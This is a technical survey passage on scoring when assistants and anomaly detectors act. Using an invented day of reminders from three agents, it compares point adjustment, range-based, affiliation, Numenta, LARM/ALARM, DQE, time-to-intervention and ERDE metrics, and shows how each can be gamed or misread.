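A machine fault may last for hundreds of readings, and researchers in anomaly detection had to decide how many of them a detector should flag. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for every reading in a labelled stretch, called a segment, if it flags at least one. As Sørbø and Ruocco explain, the reasoning was that an operator who receives one alert during a fault will look at the data and find the other anomalous readings.

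The trouble is that a long segment is easy to hit by accident. Suppose a detector flags 2% of all points at random. It misses any one point with probability 0.98, so it misses all 100 points of a segment with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13. It therefore catches the segment with probability

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

In a recording of 10,000 points with five such segments, the random detector, which ignores the data, flags on average 10 of the 500 anomalous points and 190 of the 9,500 normal ones. Its point-by-point F1 is about 0.03. Point adjustment raises the 10 correct points to about 434, because the detector flags at least one point in 87% of the segments on average, but leaves the 190 false alarms unchanged. Precision rises from 0.05 to about 0.70, and F1 rises to about 0.77.

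The operator's situation can justify the high recall but not the high precision, since most of the alerts the operator received were still false. Sørbø and Ruocco therefore recommend counting recall by segment and precision by point, before any adjustment, which lowers the random detector's F1 to about 0.09. Other methods set stricter conditions for counting a segment as detected. One requires the detector to flag a minimum share of the segment, such as 20%, which a detector that flags 2% of points at random will almost never do. Another accepts only detections near the start. If the detector must flag one of the first ten points, the random detector's chance of catching the segment falls from 87% to 18%.

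Point adjustment would also distort the scores for the example day. An agent that acted at random in 2% of the 600 minutes would act about 12 times, as often as Eager. If each minute in a window counted as a point, the random agent's point-adjusted F1 would be about 0.67. Eager would score 0.97 and Cautious 0.88, although Cautious scores higher under ordinary F1. Eager's four hits would count as 115 true positives, one for each minute of open windows, while its eight false alarms would count as only eight false positives.

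One-to-one matching largely prevents this, because each window counts for at most one hit, however long it is. The random agent would get about 1.6 hits from its 12 interventions, for an F1 of 0.20. Long windows are still easier to hit by chance. The random agent has a 70% chance of hitting the one-hour prescription window but only a 10% chance of hitting the five-minute window for the school's call.

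### Range-based scoring

Instead of giving a whole segment to a detector that touched it once, a scorer can reward the detector for how much it covered. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, proposed a range-based score that does this. The recall for one segment is

recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap.

Existence is 1 if the detector flagged any point in the segment and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the segment that it flagged. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit the detector gets for flagging any point at all. If it flags one point in a segment of 100, it gets a recall of 0.01 when α is 0, and full recall, as under point adjustment, when α is 1.

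The overlap can give some positions more weight than others. With equal weights, flagging the first ten of 100 points scores 0.10. Tatbul and colleagues suggest a weighting for urgent tasks that gives the first ten points 0.19 and the last ten 0.01. A separate factor can penalise fragmented detections. A detector that flags 40 points in one block scores 0.40 with equal weights, but a typical penalty divides this by four if the points are in four separate blocks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, object that this can lower a detector's score for gaps that hardly matter in continuous monitoring.

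A more serious weakness of range-based precision is that it averages over the detector's separate predictions, so a prediction one point long counts as much as one that covers half the recording. Huet and colleagues exploited this with a deliberately useless detector. It flags alternate points in one easy-to-find anomaly, which produces many tiny correct predictions, and then flags everything outside that anomaly. On data from a water-treatment testbed with 35 anomalies, this detector had a range-based F1 of 0.99, while the best of three real detectors had 0.46.

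An assistant could gain in the same way if every alert inside a window counted as correct. Eager's precision is 4/12, or 0.33. If it repeated the clinic reminder 20 more times before 09:30, its precision would rise to 24/32, or 0.75.

### Affiliation scoring

Range-based scoring gives no credit to a detection that just misses a labelled event. Huet and colleagues proposed affiliation scoring, which measures how far the detection was from the event. It divides the timeline into one zone per event by assigning each moment to the nearest event. Within each zone, it compares the distance between detection and event with the distance a random guess would give.

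In the example day, the zone for the clinic reminder starts at 08:00 and ends at 09:55, halfway to the window for the school's call. Eager's alert at 08:55 is five minutes from the reminder's window. Of the 115 minutes in the zone, 75 are at least that far from the window, so the alert scores 75/115, or 0.65. The alert at 09:02 is inside the window and scores 1, while the one at 08:10 scores 0.09. Eager's precision in this zone is the average of the three scores, 0.58. One-to-one matching without a tolerance would count one hit from three alerts, for a precision of 0.33.

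Recall works in the other direction, from the event to the nearest detections. The final precision and recall are averages over the zones, so a burst of errors in one zone cannot outweigh the results in the others. This defeats the trick that worked against range-based scoring, but a detector with no skill can still score well. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision of about 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. On a record of New York taxi passengers, the useless detector scored 0.70, and the best of three real detectors scored 0.67, the same as one that flags everything. Huet and colleagues interpret a precision near 0.5 as no better than chance, so a reader has to compare affiliation scores with that level, not with zero. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports a median affiliation F1 of 0.68 for a single random attempt.

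Affiliation scoring also does not penalize repeated alerts. Five alerts inside the clinic window would have a precision of 1, the same as one alert. And it gives partial credit to alerts before or after the window. A reminder at 09:40 would score 0.57, which might be reasonable if the label could be off by ten minutes, but not if the user has to leave by 09:30.

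## Rewards that depend on how early or late the action comes

A time-dependent reward gives a hit less credit the later it comes, so Eager's clinic reminder at 09:02 earns more than Slow's at 09:28. The simplest version falls in a straight line:

reward = 1 − λ × position in the window

A hit's position in the window runs from 0 at the opening to 1 at the close. The timing weight λ sets how much credit a hit loses by the end of the window. At λ = 0, every hit earns 1. At λ = 1, the credit falls from 1 at the opening to 0 at the close. Eager's clinic reminder comes 2 minutes into a 30-minute window, so at λ = 1 it earns 1 − 2/30, or 0.93.

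| Reward at λ = 1 | Eager | Cautious | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for the clinic | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Let the school's call through | 1.00 | none | 0.20 |
| Collect the prescription | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Moved meeting | 0.95 | none | 0.10 |
| Total | 3.80 | 1.67 | 0.45 |

Slow has as many hits as Eager but only 12% of the credit, and it scores lower than Cautious even though Cautious missed two opportunities. These totals count only hits, so Eager's eight false alarms have not yet lowered its score.

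Because position is measured relative to the window's length, a minute's delay lowers the reward more in a short window. It takes 0.20 off the reward for letting the school's call through, but less than 0.02 off the reward for the prescription reminder. That is reasonable if short windows mark urgent needs. But if an annotator draws a window too wide, the reward falls too little for each minute of delay.

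### Four shapes

Using a straight line means assuming that every minute of delay does equal harm. The table compares this line with three other shapes and gives each agent's total for the example day. The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve from the Numenta benchmark. The peaked reward rises in a straight line to the middle of the window and then falls.

| Shape | Start | Quarter | Middle | Three quarters | End | Eager | Cautious | Slow |
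|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Straight line, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.80 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 | 3.93 | 1.94 | 1.08 |
| Peak in the middle | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

A step function suits help that is equally useful any time before a deadline, such as the prescription reminder. A straight line suits help that someone is waiting for. For example, a cook waiting for the next instruction loses a second for every second of delay. The sigmoid suits the clinic reminder, because 09:02 and 09:09 both leave plenty of time to get ready, while every minute after 09:20 matters.

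A score that peaks in the middle suits spoken guidance, which can interrupt if it comes too soon, and the FLUID ratings favoured such a score. But it would be a bad choice for the school's call, where the earliest moment is best. It also ranks the three agents in the reverse of the order given by the straight line. A benchmark that mixes several kinds of help therefore needs a score shape chosen for each opportunity.

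### The Numenta score

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark has about 365,000 readings across 58 files, from sources such as servers, industrial machines and social media. The first 15% of each file is not scored, so that a detector can learn what is normal. Each labelled anomaly sits at the centre of a window. The windows in a file are equally long and together cover 10% of it. Lavin and Ahmad found that the final scores changed little when the windows covered between 5% and 20% of the file.

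Half of each window lies before the labelled anomaly, because the benchmark is meant to reward early warning. In one file, a machine's temperature pattern changed subtly before a catastrophic failure, and only Numenta's own detector flagged the change. In a mailing-list reply, Lavin advised a user against only checking whether a window contains a detection, since that ignores the value of early detection.

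The scoring has five steps:

1. Count the earliest detection in each window as a hit and ignore any others in the same window.
2. Give the hit a value of 2/(1 + e^(5y)) − 1. Here y is the position measured back from the end of the window, in window lengths, so it is −1 at the start and 0 at the end.
3. Count every detection outside a window as a false alarm. One that comes before the first window gets −1. One that comes after a window gets a value from the same formula, which starts near 0 and soon approaches −1.
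4. Multiply these values by the weights for hits and false alarms, and subtract a fixed amount for each miss.
5. Rescale the total so that a silent detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The perfect detector acts at the start of every window and never raises a false alarm.

score = 100 × (total − silent total) / (perfect total − silent total)

The benchmark has three sets of weights, called profiles. Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams*, list them:

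| Profile | Hit | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | −0.11 | −1 |
| Reward few false alarms | 1 | −0.22 | −1 |
| Reward few misses | 1 | −0.11 | −2 |

Lavin and Ahmad based the standard weights on the window size. The weight of 0.11 is about one ninth, the ratio of readings inside windows to readings outside. They call the other two profiles somewhat arbitrary and let users set their own weights.

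Their published example has one window and five detections. The first comes before the window and costs 0.11. Two fall inside it, and the earlier one earns 0.9999. The fourth comes soon after the window, where the formula gives −0.8093, so it costs 0.8093 × 0.11, or 0.0890. The last comes much later and costs the full 0.11:

−0.11 + 0.9999 − 0.0890 − 0.11 = 0.6909

The softer penalty after a window makes sense for a monitoring system, since a late detection is probably a slow response to a real anomaly. For an assistant, though, acting early can be more useful than acting late. A user would much rather get a clinic reminder at 08:59 than at 09:31, but the penalty would be 0.11 for the earlier reminder and only 0.009 for the later one. Either agent would also lose 1 for a miss if it did not act inside the window.

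### One formula, three versions

The formula in step 2 is the one in the benchmark's scoring code. The formula that Lavin and Ahmad printed is different:

(hit weight − false-alarm weight) / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

They state that it equals zero at the end of the window. With a hit weight of 1, that is true only if the false-alarm weight is −1. Ishimtsev and colleagues printed another version, which ends by adding the false-alarm weight instead of subtracting 1. The three versions give different values under the standard profile:

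| | Start of window | End of window | Long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Lavin and Ahmad | 0.103 | −0.445 | −1.000 |
| Formula of Ishimtsev and colleagues | 0.993 | 0.445 | −0.110 |
| Scoring code | 0.987 | 0.000 | −0.110 |

Under Lavin and Ahmad's formula, the earliest possible hit would earn only a tenth of a point, and a hit at the end of the window would lose almost half a point. The code avoids this by fixing the curve between −1 and 1 before applying the weights. The forum user michellea, in *NAB scoring returns minus score for each true negative*, reported a false-alarm weight of 0.11 in the code, the same value that Ishimtsev and colleagues list. Two users reported the problem with the printed formula on the project's public issue tracker, Numenta's *Issues*, in December 2023 and March 2024.

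The published example also wrongly uses a value of 0.9999. Within a window, the formula gives at most 0.987, at the very start. A value of 0.9999 would need a detection almost two window lengths before the window's end. The code also gives 0.987 at the start, because it puts a window's first reading at a position of exactly −1. With that value, the example comes to 0.678. Neither problem affects scores calculated with the benchmark's own code, but anyone who writes a scorer from the printed formulas will get different numbers.

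### Objections and repairs

*Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (Carrasco, López and colleagues, 2021) summarises Singh and Olinsky's critique that the scoring function is not clearly defined for every situation and rewards avoiding false alarms so heavily that a detector can score well with low recall.

The complaint about unclear cases is fair. Besides the three formulas, the published descriptions disagree about which window a false alarm belongs to. Lavin and Ahmad measure a false alarm's distance from the window before it. Ishimtsev and colleagues match each detection to the first window that ends after it, which removes the soft penalty between windows.

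The complaint about recall depends on what recall means. If it is the share of anomalous readings that a detector flags, low recall is intended, because one detection per window is enough. The standard profile is also not especially lenient when recall means the share of anomalies found, since a detector that finds half of them at the first possible moment and raises no false alarms scores 50. On the example day, the score is too lenient towards false alarms. Eager scores 88.8 despite eight false alarms in ten hours, while Slow scores 61.1 and Cautious 49.6. The same false-alarm weight matters more in a file with thousands of readings, where an unstable detector can raise hundreds of alarms.

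Carrasco and colleagues tried to fix the score for factory maintenance, where a warning is useful only before the failure. They divide the time before each failure into intervals of equal length. The last interval is positive, meaning the detector should raise an alarm in it, and the others are negative. They plot the share of positive intervals with an alarm against the share of negative ones, for every alarm threshold and for several interval lengths. An optional weighting based on the Numenta curve rewards earlier alarms. The method avoids a fixed penalty for false alarms and shows how performance depends on the interval length. However, the result is a surface instead of one number, and a user still has to choose a threshold before using the detector.

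In the 2015 results, a detector that produced random numbers also scored surprisingly well, with 16.8 on the standard profile and 25.9 on the one that penalizes misses more heavily. Lavin and Ahmad attribute this to the benchmark's threshold search, which picks the threshold that gives each detector its best score on the test data.

The weights contribute too. A single random guess has about a 10% chance of landing in a window. If it does, it earns 0.73 on average and avoids the miss penalty of 1, for a gain of 1.73. Otherwise it costs 0.11. The expected result is positive:

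0.10 × 1.73 − 0.90 × 0.11 ≈ 0.07

A detector with no information should therefore guess at least once. When the penalty for a miss is 2, the expected gain from a guess rises to about 0.17. When the penalty for a false alarm is 0.22, a guess loses about 0.03 on average. The random detector still scored 5.8 on that profile, so the threshold search probably explains part of its score.

### LARM and ALARM

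Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, defined nine properties that a good score should have. For example, finding one more anomaly should raise the score, a repeated alarm should lower it, and an earlier first alarm should score higher than a later one if all else is equal. None of the 37 existing measures they examined had all nine properties.

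The Numenta score always satisfies only one of the nine properties, the preference for an earlier first alarm. It satisfies two more if the weights are suitable. It fails the property on repeated alarms because it ignores them. It also fails the property that the timing of a false alarm should make no difference, because it deliberately penalizes alarms less when they come just after a window. This second failure is a defect only if one accepts that property. Wagner and colleagues assume that the labels are exactly right, which leaves no reason to be lenient about an alarm after the window.

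They then built two scores that satisfy their requirements. In LARM, each detected anomaly earns

(1 + α) / 2^k

where k is the number of alarms raised during the anomaly, and α is a bonus between 0 and 1 for early and complete detection. A second alarm therefore halves the credit. LARM averages this over all anomalies and subtracts at least 2 for each false alarm. Since the average is always below 1, a single false alarm outweighs every hit, and a detector with one false alarm scores worse than a silent one.

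ALARM is more forgiving. It adds the number of detected anomalies to the average credit for each one, then subtracts the number of false alarms divided by a tolerance, which is 2 by default. It also subtracts up to 1 for the total number of readings wrongly flagged. On the example day, with one reading per minute and default settings, the scores are:

| | Eager | Cautious | Slow | Silent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
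| Numenta, standard profile | 88.8 | 49.6 | 61.1 | 0 |
| LARM | −16.9 | 0.25 | −3.5 | 0 |
| ALARM | −0.26 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0 |

Each score ranks a different agent first. LARM suits a system that its owner would switch off after one false alarm. Most people would be far more tolerant of a reminder app. ALARM ranks the agents in the same order as F1.

Neither score rewards promptness much here. By default, the bonus α halves with every reading, from 0.5 in the first minute of a window to 0.25 in the second. A clinic reminder at 09:02 earns 0.56 and one at 09:10 earns 0.50, but delaying it further to 09:28 lowers the score by less than 0.001. The nine properties require an earlier alarm to score higher but leave the size of the difference open. Someone who cares about the difference between 09:10 and 09:28 would have to choose another bonus, which the definition allows.

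### DQE and near misses

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, make the opposite assumption about labels, arguing that the boundaries of an anomaly are often unclear, so a detection just outside them still carries information. DQE gives each event its own stretch of the timeline, made up of the event, a near-miss zone on either side, and a false-alarm zone beyond.

DQE gives any detection during the event full credit for capturing it, however late it comes. In the near-miss zones, credit is the product of three terms that fall linearly with, respectively, the gap between the event and the closest detection, the average distance of the detections, and their total duration. In the false-alarm zone, the score falls as false alarms take up more time and become more scattered. DQE combines the three parts, then averages the result over events and over all possible alarm thresholds.

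In a constructed test, Li and colleagues moved a detection step by step away from an event. DQE fell from 0.67 to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.15, while ordinary F1 was zero at every position. In another test, splitting the same total duration of false alarms into more separate alarms lowered DQE from 0.68 to 0.54, while F1 stayed at 0.13. The penalty for split alarms is also meant to stop random detections from scoring well, as they can under affiliation scoring.

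The near-miss credit treats early and late errors alike, which is a drawback for an assistant. Suppose the near-miss zone extends 30 minutes on each side of the clinic window. A single reminder at either 08:55 or 09:35 would score about 0.58 out of 1, although only the earlier one would get the user to the clinic on time. A single reminder at either 09:02 or 09:28 would score 1.

DQE can also reward an unnecessary alert. If an agent captures the event but also raises a distant false alarm, DQE sets the near-miss part of the score to zero unless the near-miss zone contains a detection. Eager's alert at 08:10 is such a false alarm, so with its hit at 09:02, Eager would score about 29% higher for the clinic if it also sent the alert at 08:55. The width of the near-miss zone is another open problem. The default is half of the data's repeating cycle, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the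 right width may vary between applications. A person's day has no cycle that would determine how early a clinic reminder can be.

### Should early and late errors cost the same?

ALARM penalizes an alarm more for starting too early than for ending too late. The penalty is 1.5 for an alarm that starts before an anomaly and continues into it, and 0.5 for one that continues after the anomaly has ended. An alarm unconnected to any anomaly gets a penalty of 1. Wagner and colleagues reason that an operator who checks an early alarm will see nothing wrong and may dismiss it, and so miss the real fault. An alarm that runs too long at least concerns a fault the system found, and it is often hard to say exactly when a fault ended.

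These reasons apply to a control room. For an assistant, whether it is worse to act early or late depends on the kind of help. An early reminder about a clinic appointment is mostly a small distraction, while a late one is useless. With step-by-step instructions, being early can be worse. Someone told to close a machine before the parts are in place may spoil the work, but if the instruction comes ten seconds late, they only have to wait.

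Andrist, Bohus and colleagues designed the measures in *Great! The Next Step Is* (2026) around this difference. They used recordings of people following a headset's instructions for practical tasks, such as making a badge in a button press. The original system waited for people to say they had finished a step. The researchers tested whether current models could tell from the recordings when to move on. Annotators marked when the objects were in the correct final state for each of 1,179 steps.

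The first measure is the share of the available time that the model saves. If the correct state begins ten seconds before the person asks for the next step, and the model would have spoken 1.5 seconds into that period, it saves 8.5 of the 10 seconds, or 85%. This is the straight-line reward with λ = 1. The second measure is the share of steps in which the model would have moved on when the objects were not in the correct state. The researchers report it separately because they consider this the most serious error.

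| | Moved on at the wrong time | Possible time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait as long as an expert took | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Wait ten seconds longer than the expert | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a camera image every second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with video | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0% | 31.9% |

Gemini with video had the best accuracy and F1 and saved the most time, but it would have moved on wrongly in almost half the steps. When the same model looked at images and chose when to check again, it saved less time but made less than a quarter as many of these errors. If every step offered the same amount of time to save, video would be better only if the penalty for moving on wrongly were less than about 36% of the time a perfectly timed instruction saves. The penalty is surely higher for a task that a premature instruction can ruin.

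Acting early inside the correct period can also prevent mistakes. Some people in the recordings finished a step correctly but then doubted it and undid their work. A prompt confirmation could have stopped them, and a measure of time saved does not capture that benefit. Andrist and colleagues worked from recordings, so nobody heard the models' instructions and the study could not measure how much harm premature ones do. Setting the penalties for early and late errors is therefore still a matter of judgement. The penalty for early errors probably matters more at present, because Pei and colleagues found that premature help was more common than belated help.

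## Time to intervention and the cost of delay

A time-dependent reward converts delay into a score. Many benchmarks also report the delay itself in seconds or minutes, which is easier to interpret and does not depend on a timing weight.

Time to intervention runs from the start of the valid window to the first intervention matched to it. Signed timing error is the intervention time minus the ideal time, so it is negative when the agent acts early and positive when it acts late. If the ideal time for the clinic reminder is 09:10, Eager's reminder at 09:02 has a time to intervention of 2 minutes and a signed timing error of −8 minutes. Slow's reminder at 09:28 has a time to intervention of 28 minutes and a signed timing error of +18 minutes.

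The mean signed error shows whether an agent tends to act early or late, but early and late errors cancel out, so an agent that gives one reminder ten minutes early and another ten minutes late scores zero. Researchers therefore also report the mean absolute error, which ignores the sign, and a measure of spread. For time to intervention, the median is often more informative than the mean, because one very long delay can greatly raise the mean.

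| | Delay on each hit (minutes) | Median | Mean | Range | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2, 0, 5, 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0–5 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 5, 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5–10 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 28, 4, 55, 18 | 23.0 | 26.3 | 4–55 | 1.00 |

In ProactEgoMem, Liao and colleagues found a mean absolute timing error of 2.07 seconds when models only had to send a message, and 3.02 seconds when they had to start a recording or tracking tool. The errors had a standard deviation of about two seconds in both cases, so moving every response by the same amount would still leave many of them far from the right moment.

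### Delay measured only on hits

A missed opportunity has no time to intervention, so the averages cover only hits, and an agent can improve them by helping less. For example, Slow's mean delay is 26 minutes. If it stayed silent about the clinic and the prescription, its two slowest hits, the mean would fall to 11 minutes, but the user would get two fewer reminders.

This can happen even when nobody is trying to game the score. Opportunities with obvious signs are likely to be both easier to catch and quicker to recognise, so an agent that catches only those looks fast.

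ProactEgoMem's main timing score is flawed because it leaves out misses and false alarms. It is the share of matched actions that start within 0.2 seconds of the labelled moment. The benchmark's everyday videos cover three tasks: capturing information such as the text on a label, tracking the state of objects such as a running tap, and tracking where objects are. The table shows the model with the best timing score on each task when models only had to send a message, followed by the results with the highest recall and F1. All figures are percentages.

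| | Within 0.2 s | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best timing, information: VideoLLM-Online | 28.0 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Best timing, object state: Qwen3.5-9B | 27.2 | 1.6 | 46.1 | 3.0 |
| Best timing, location: VideoLLaMA3-7B | 28.8 | 0.5 | 20.6 | 0.9 |
| Highest recall: Inkling-Small, information | 16.7 | 1.9 | 79.5 | 3.7 |
| Highest F1: Qwen3.6-27B, object state | 15.4 | 14.8 | 26.6 | 19.0 |

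The three models with the best timing scores all have a precision below 2%. VideoLLaMA3-7B sent about 200 messages for each one that matched a labelled moment. These models probably scored well on timing because they sent so many messages that some landed close to the right moment. If the scorer matched each moment to the nearest message, an agent with no sense of timing could beat every model in the table on timing by sending a suitable message every second. It would come within 0.2 seconds of a randomly placed moment 40% of the time.

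Very low recall can also make a timing figure meaningless. On laboratory videos, VideoLLaMA3-7B had a mean timing error of only 0.28 seconds when tracking the state of objects, but it caught about ten of the 831 opportunities (1.2%). The published results list an error of 0.00 seconds for models that matched nothing, so sorting by timing error would put those models first.

The same problem affects comparisons between settings. Liao and colleagues compared ten models on three tasks, using everyday and laboratory videos. Recall was lower on the laboratory videos in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and mean recall fell from 28.5% to 15.5%. Yet the best timing score rose from 28.8% to 50.0%. They recommend reporting timing together with the share of opportunities caught, so that a model's silence is not mistaken for good timing.

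### Including the misses

The easiest remedy is to print recall next to the delay. Readers can then see that Cautious's median of 7.5 minutes covers only half of its opportunities. But this does not settle which agent is better when one is faster and the other catches more opportunities.

To get a single number, a scorer can count each miss as a delay equal to the full length of its window. If Slow dropped its two slowest hits, its mean delay would then rise from 26 to 28 minutes instead of falling to 11. However, a miss in a short window adds little to the total delay. The missed call from the school adds only five minutes to Cautious's total, so Cautious has a mean of 10 minutes and still looks much faster than Slow.

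Dividing each delay by the length of its window corrects this. Eager's average delay is then 5% of the window, Cautious's 58% and Slow's 89%. These figures equal one minus the average straight-line reward at λ = 1, so a miss is still penalized no more than a hit at the last moment. A user whose child's school could not get through would probably consider the miss worse.

A cumulative curve shows the share of all opportunities that the agent has caught within a given time of their windows opening. Missed opportunities keep the curve below 100%, so there is no need to choose a delay for them.

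| Minutes after the window opened | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cautious | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slow | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Cautious is ahead of Slow at 10 minutes, level with it at 20 and behind it at 30. *Cogniscope* (2025), a system that looks for signs of early cognitive decline in people's social media use, plots this kind of curve in days. The share of affected people it has identified rises sharply in the first week and then levels off near 100%.

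An agent can usually catch more opportunities early by raising more false alarms, which the curve does not show. *Cogniscope* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for the same kind of task, also compares models at fixed false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so that a model cannot appear faster just because it raises more false alarms.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Delay can also be useful, because an agent that waits may learn more. Research on early classification treats this trade-off as a minimisation problem. A program receives measurements one at a time and has to classify the series, for example by whether a hospital patient needs surgery. After each measurement, it can answer or wait for another.

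Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, score a program by its average cost over all series:

average cost = average of (misclassification cost + delay cost)

In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1 and a correct one costs 0. The delay cost grows in a straight line:

delay cost = α × t / T

Here t is the time of the decision, T is the length of the series, and the delay slope α is the penalty for waiting until the end. Every series counts, including those the program gets wrong, so a program cannot look fast by failing on the hard ones.

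Suppose an assistant has ten minutes to work out from a phone's movements whether the phone's owner has remembered to leave for the clinic. The table gives an invented chance of error at each time and the resulting expected cost for four slopes.

| | 2 min | 4 min | 6 min | 8 min | 10 min | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | |
| Cost at α = 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10 min |
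| Cost at α = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 8 min |
| Cost at α = 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 6 min |
| Cost at α = 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 2 min |

The assistant should wait as long as new evidence lowers the expected cost of error by more than the delay adds. At α = 0.4, two more minutes of delay add 0.08. The chance of error falls by 0.10 between the fourth and sixth minutes, so the assistant should wait. It falls by only 0.05 over the next two minutes, so the assistant should answer at the sixth minute.

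In practice, a program does not know how its chance of error will change. The algorithms of Achenchabe and colleagues estimate the change from similar series in the training data. At each step, they predict the total cost of answering now and at every later step, and answer now only if no later step has a lower predicted cost. On 45 datasets, their best algorithm had a significantly lower average cost than a leading method that used only the information available so far.

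The advantage disappeared when the algorithms could look only one step ahead. This suggests that the gain came from anticipating when useful evidence would arrive. A program that looks only one step ahead may answer too soon if the next measurement will add little but the one after it would settle the question.

The researchers also calculated the lowest cost each program could have achieved with the whole series available in advance. The gap between this and the program's actual cost shows how much acting at the wrong moment added. Without this comparison, a long delay caused by late evidence may look like poor timing.

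### One answer or a whole day

In early classification, the program must give exactly one answer for each series, no later than the last measurement. An assistant's stream may contain many opportunities or none. In the example day, a window is open for 115 of the 600 minutes. During the other 485, the assistant should do nothing, and no deadline forces it to decide.

The delay cost in early classification also starts with the first measurement, even if the series turns out to be normal. For an assistant, it should start only when the user needs help. If the user needs no help between 13:00 and 15:00, penalizing the assistant for staying silent would encourage it to interrupt.

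A classifier can make at most one error per series, while an assistant can raise any number of false alarms in an hour. The stopping calculation is therefore useful for a single opportunity, when the assistant must choose between acting now and waiting for more evidence. A benchmark that scores a whole day must also penalize interruptions made while no window is open.

### ERDE: a deadline for each decision

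The eRisk contests test whether programs can detect signs of mental illness early from people's online posts. The first was in 2017, and eRisk's *Call for Participation* announced the tenth edition for September 2026. In the 2017 contest, programs read Reddit users' posts in order and had to decide whether each user was depressed. The organisers labelled users as depressed if they had clearly said they had been diagnosed (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019, *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection*). The test set had 401 users, 52 of them depressed.

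The contest used a measure called early risk detection error, or ERDE, which gives each user a cost:

- a miss costs 1;
- a false alarm costs 52/401, or about 0.13, the share of depressed users in the test set;
- a correct silence costs 0;
- a hit after k posts costs 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)), where o is the deadline.

The score is the average over all users, usually given as a percentage, and lower is better. With a deadline of five posts, the cost of a hit rises as follows:

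| Posts read before the alert | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A late hit therefore receives almost the same penalty as a miss. Burdisso and colleagues say that an alert after the deadline counts like a false positive, but the formula penalizes it like a miss, and the penalty for a miss is nearly eight times that for a false positive.

The curve is just as steep for longer deadlines. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026), a contest entry, notes that with a deadline of 50, an alert at round 7 is penalized far less than one at round 50. But the penalty at round 40 is also below 0.0001. Nearly all of the increase comes between rounds 45 and 55, so the measure hardly distinguishes a very early alert from one shortly before the deadline.

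### What ERDE rewards

*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich, 2018) calculates error scores for systems that classify every user correctly. In the 2017 contest, programs received each user's posts in ten equal chunks. With a deadline of five posts, a perfect system that answered after the first chunk would score 10.60%. If it waited for all ten, it would score 12.97%, the same as a system that never raised an alert and so missed all 52 depressed users out of 401.

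They also considered a system that found only the 18 depressed users with fewer than ten posts per chunk. It missed the other 34 but scored 10.61%, almost the same as a perfect system. ERDE's penalty for misses should prevent a system from doing well on easy cases alone, but it did not here because the chunks were so large that an alert for most of the other users would have come too late to earn credit.

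The penalty for false alarms can also be too small. Burdisso and colleagues tested programs that could decide after every post. With a deadline of five posts, a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, had the best score, 10.6%. It found every depressed user, but its precision was only 0.14, meaning it flagged about 370 of the 401 users. Even a program that flagged everyone after their first post would score about 11.5%, better than one that never raised an alert. Other classifiers scored best with longer deadlines.

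Trotzek and colleagues proposed measuring delay as the percentage of a user's posts that the program had read, instead of the number. This removes the penalty for users with large chunks, but it can make the deadline very lenient. Users in the dataset had between 10 and 2,000 posts, so a 20% deadline would let the program read up to 400 posts.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests giving each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour. In the contest it discusses, even the negative cases were at some risk, so programs had to detect when a user's risk became serious enough to act on. A separate deadline would work much like a valid window, but someone would have to label when each user's warning signs appeared.

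The example day shows why one deadline does not suit every opportunity. If k counts minutes after the window opens and the deadline is five minutes, Slow's four hits receive a total penalty of 3.27, only slightly less than the 3.49 for Cautious's two hits and two misses. Slow's prescription reminder arrives while it is still useful, but it is penalized as much as no reminder.

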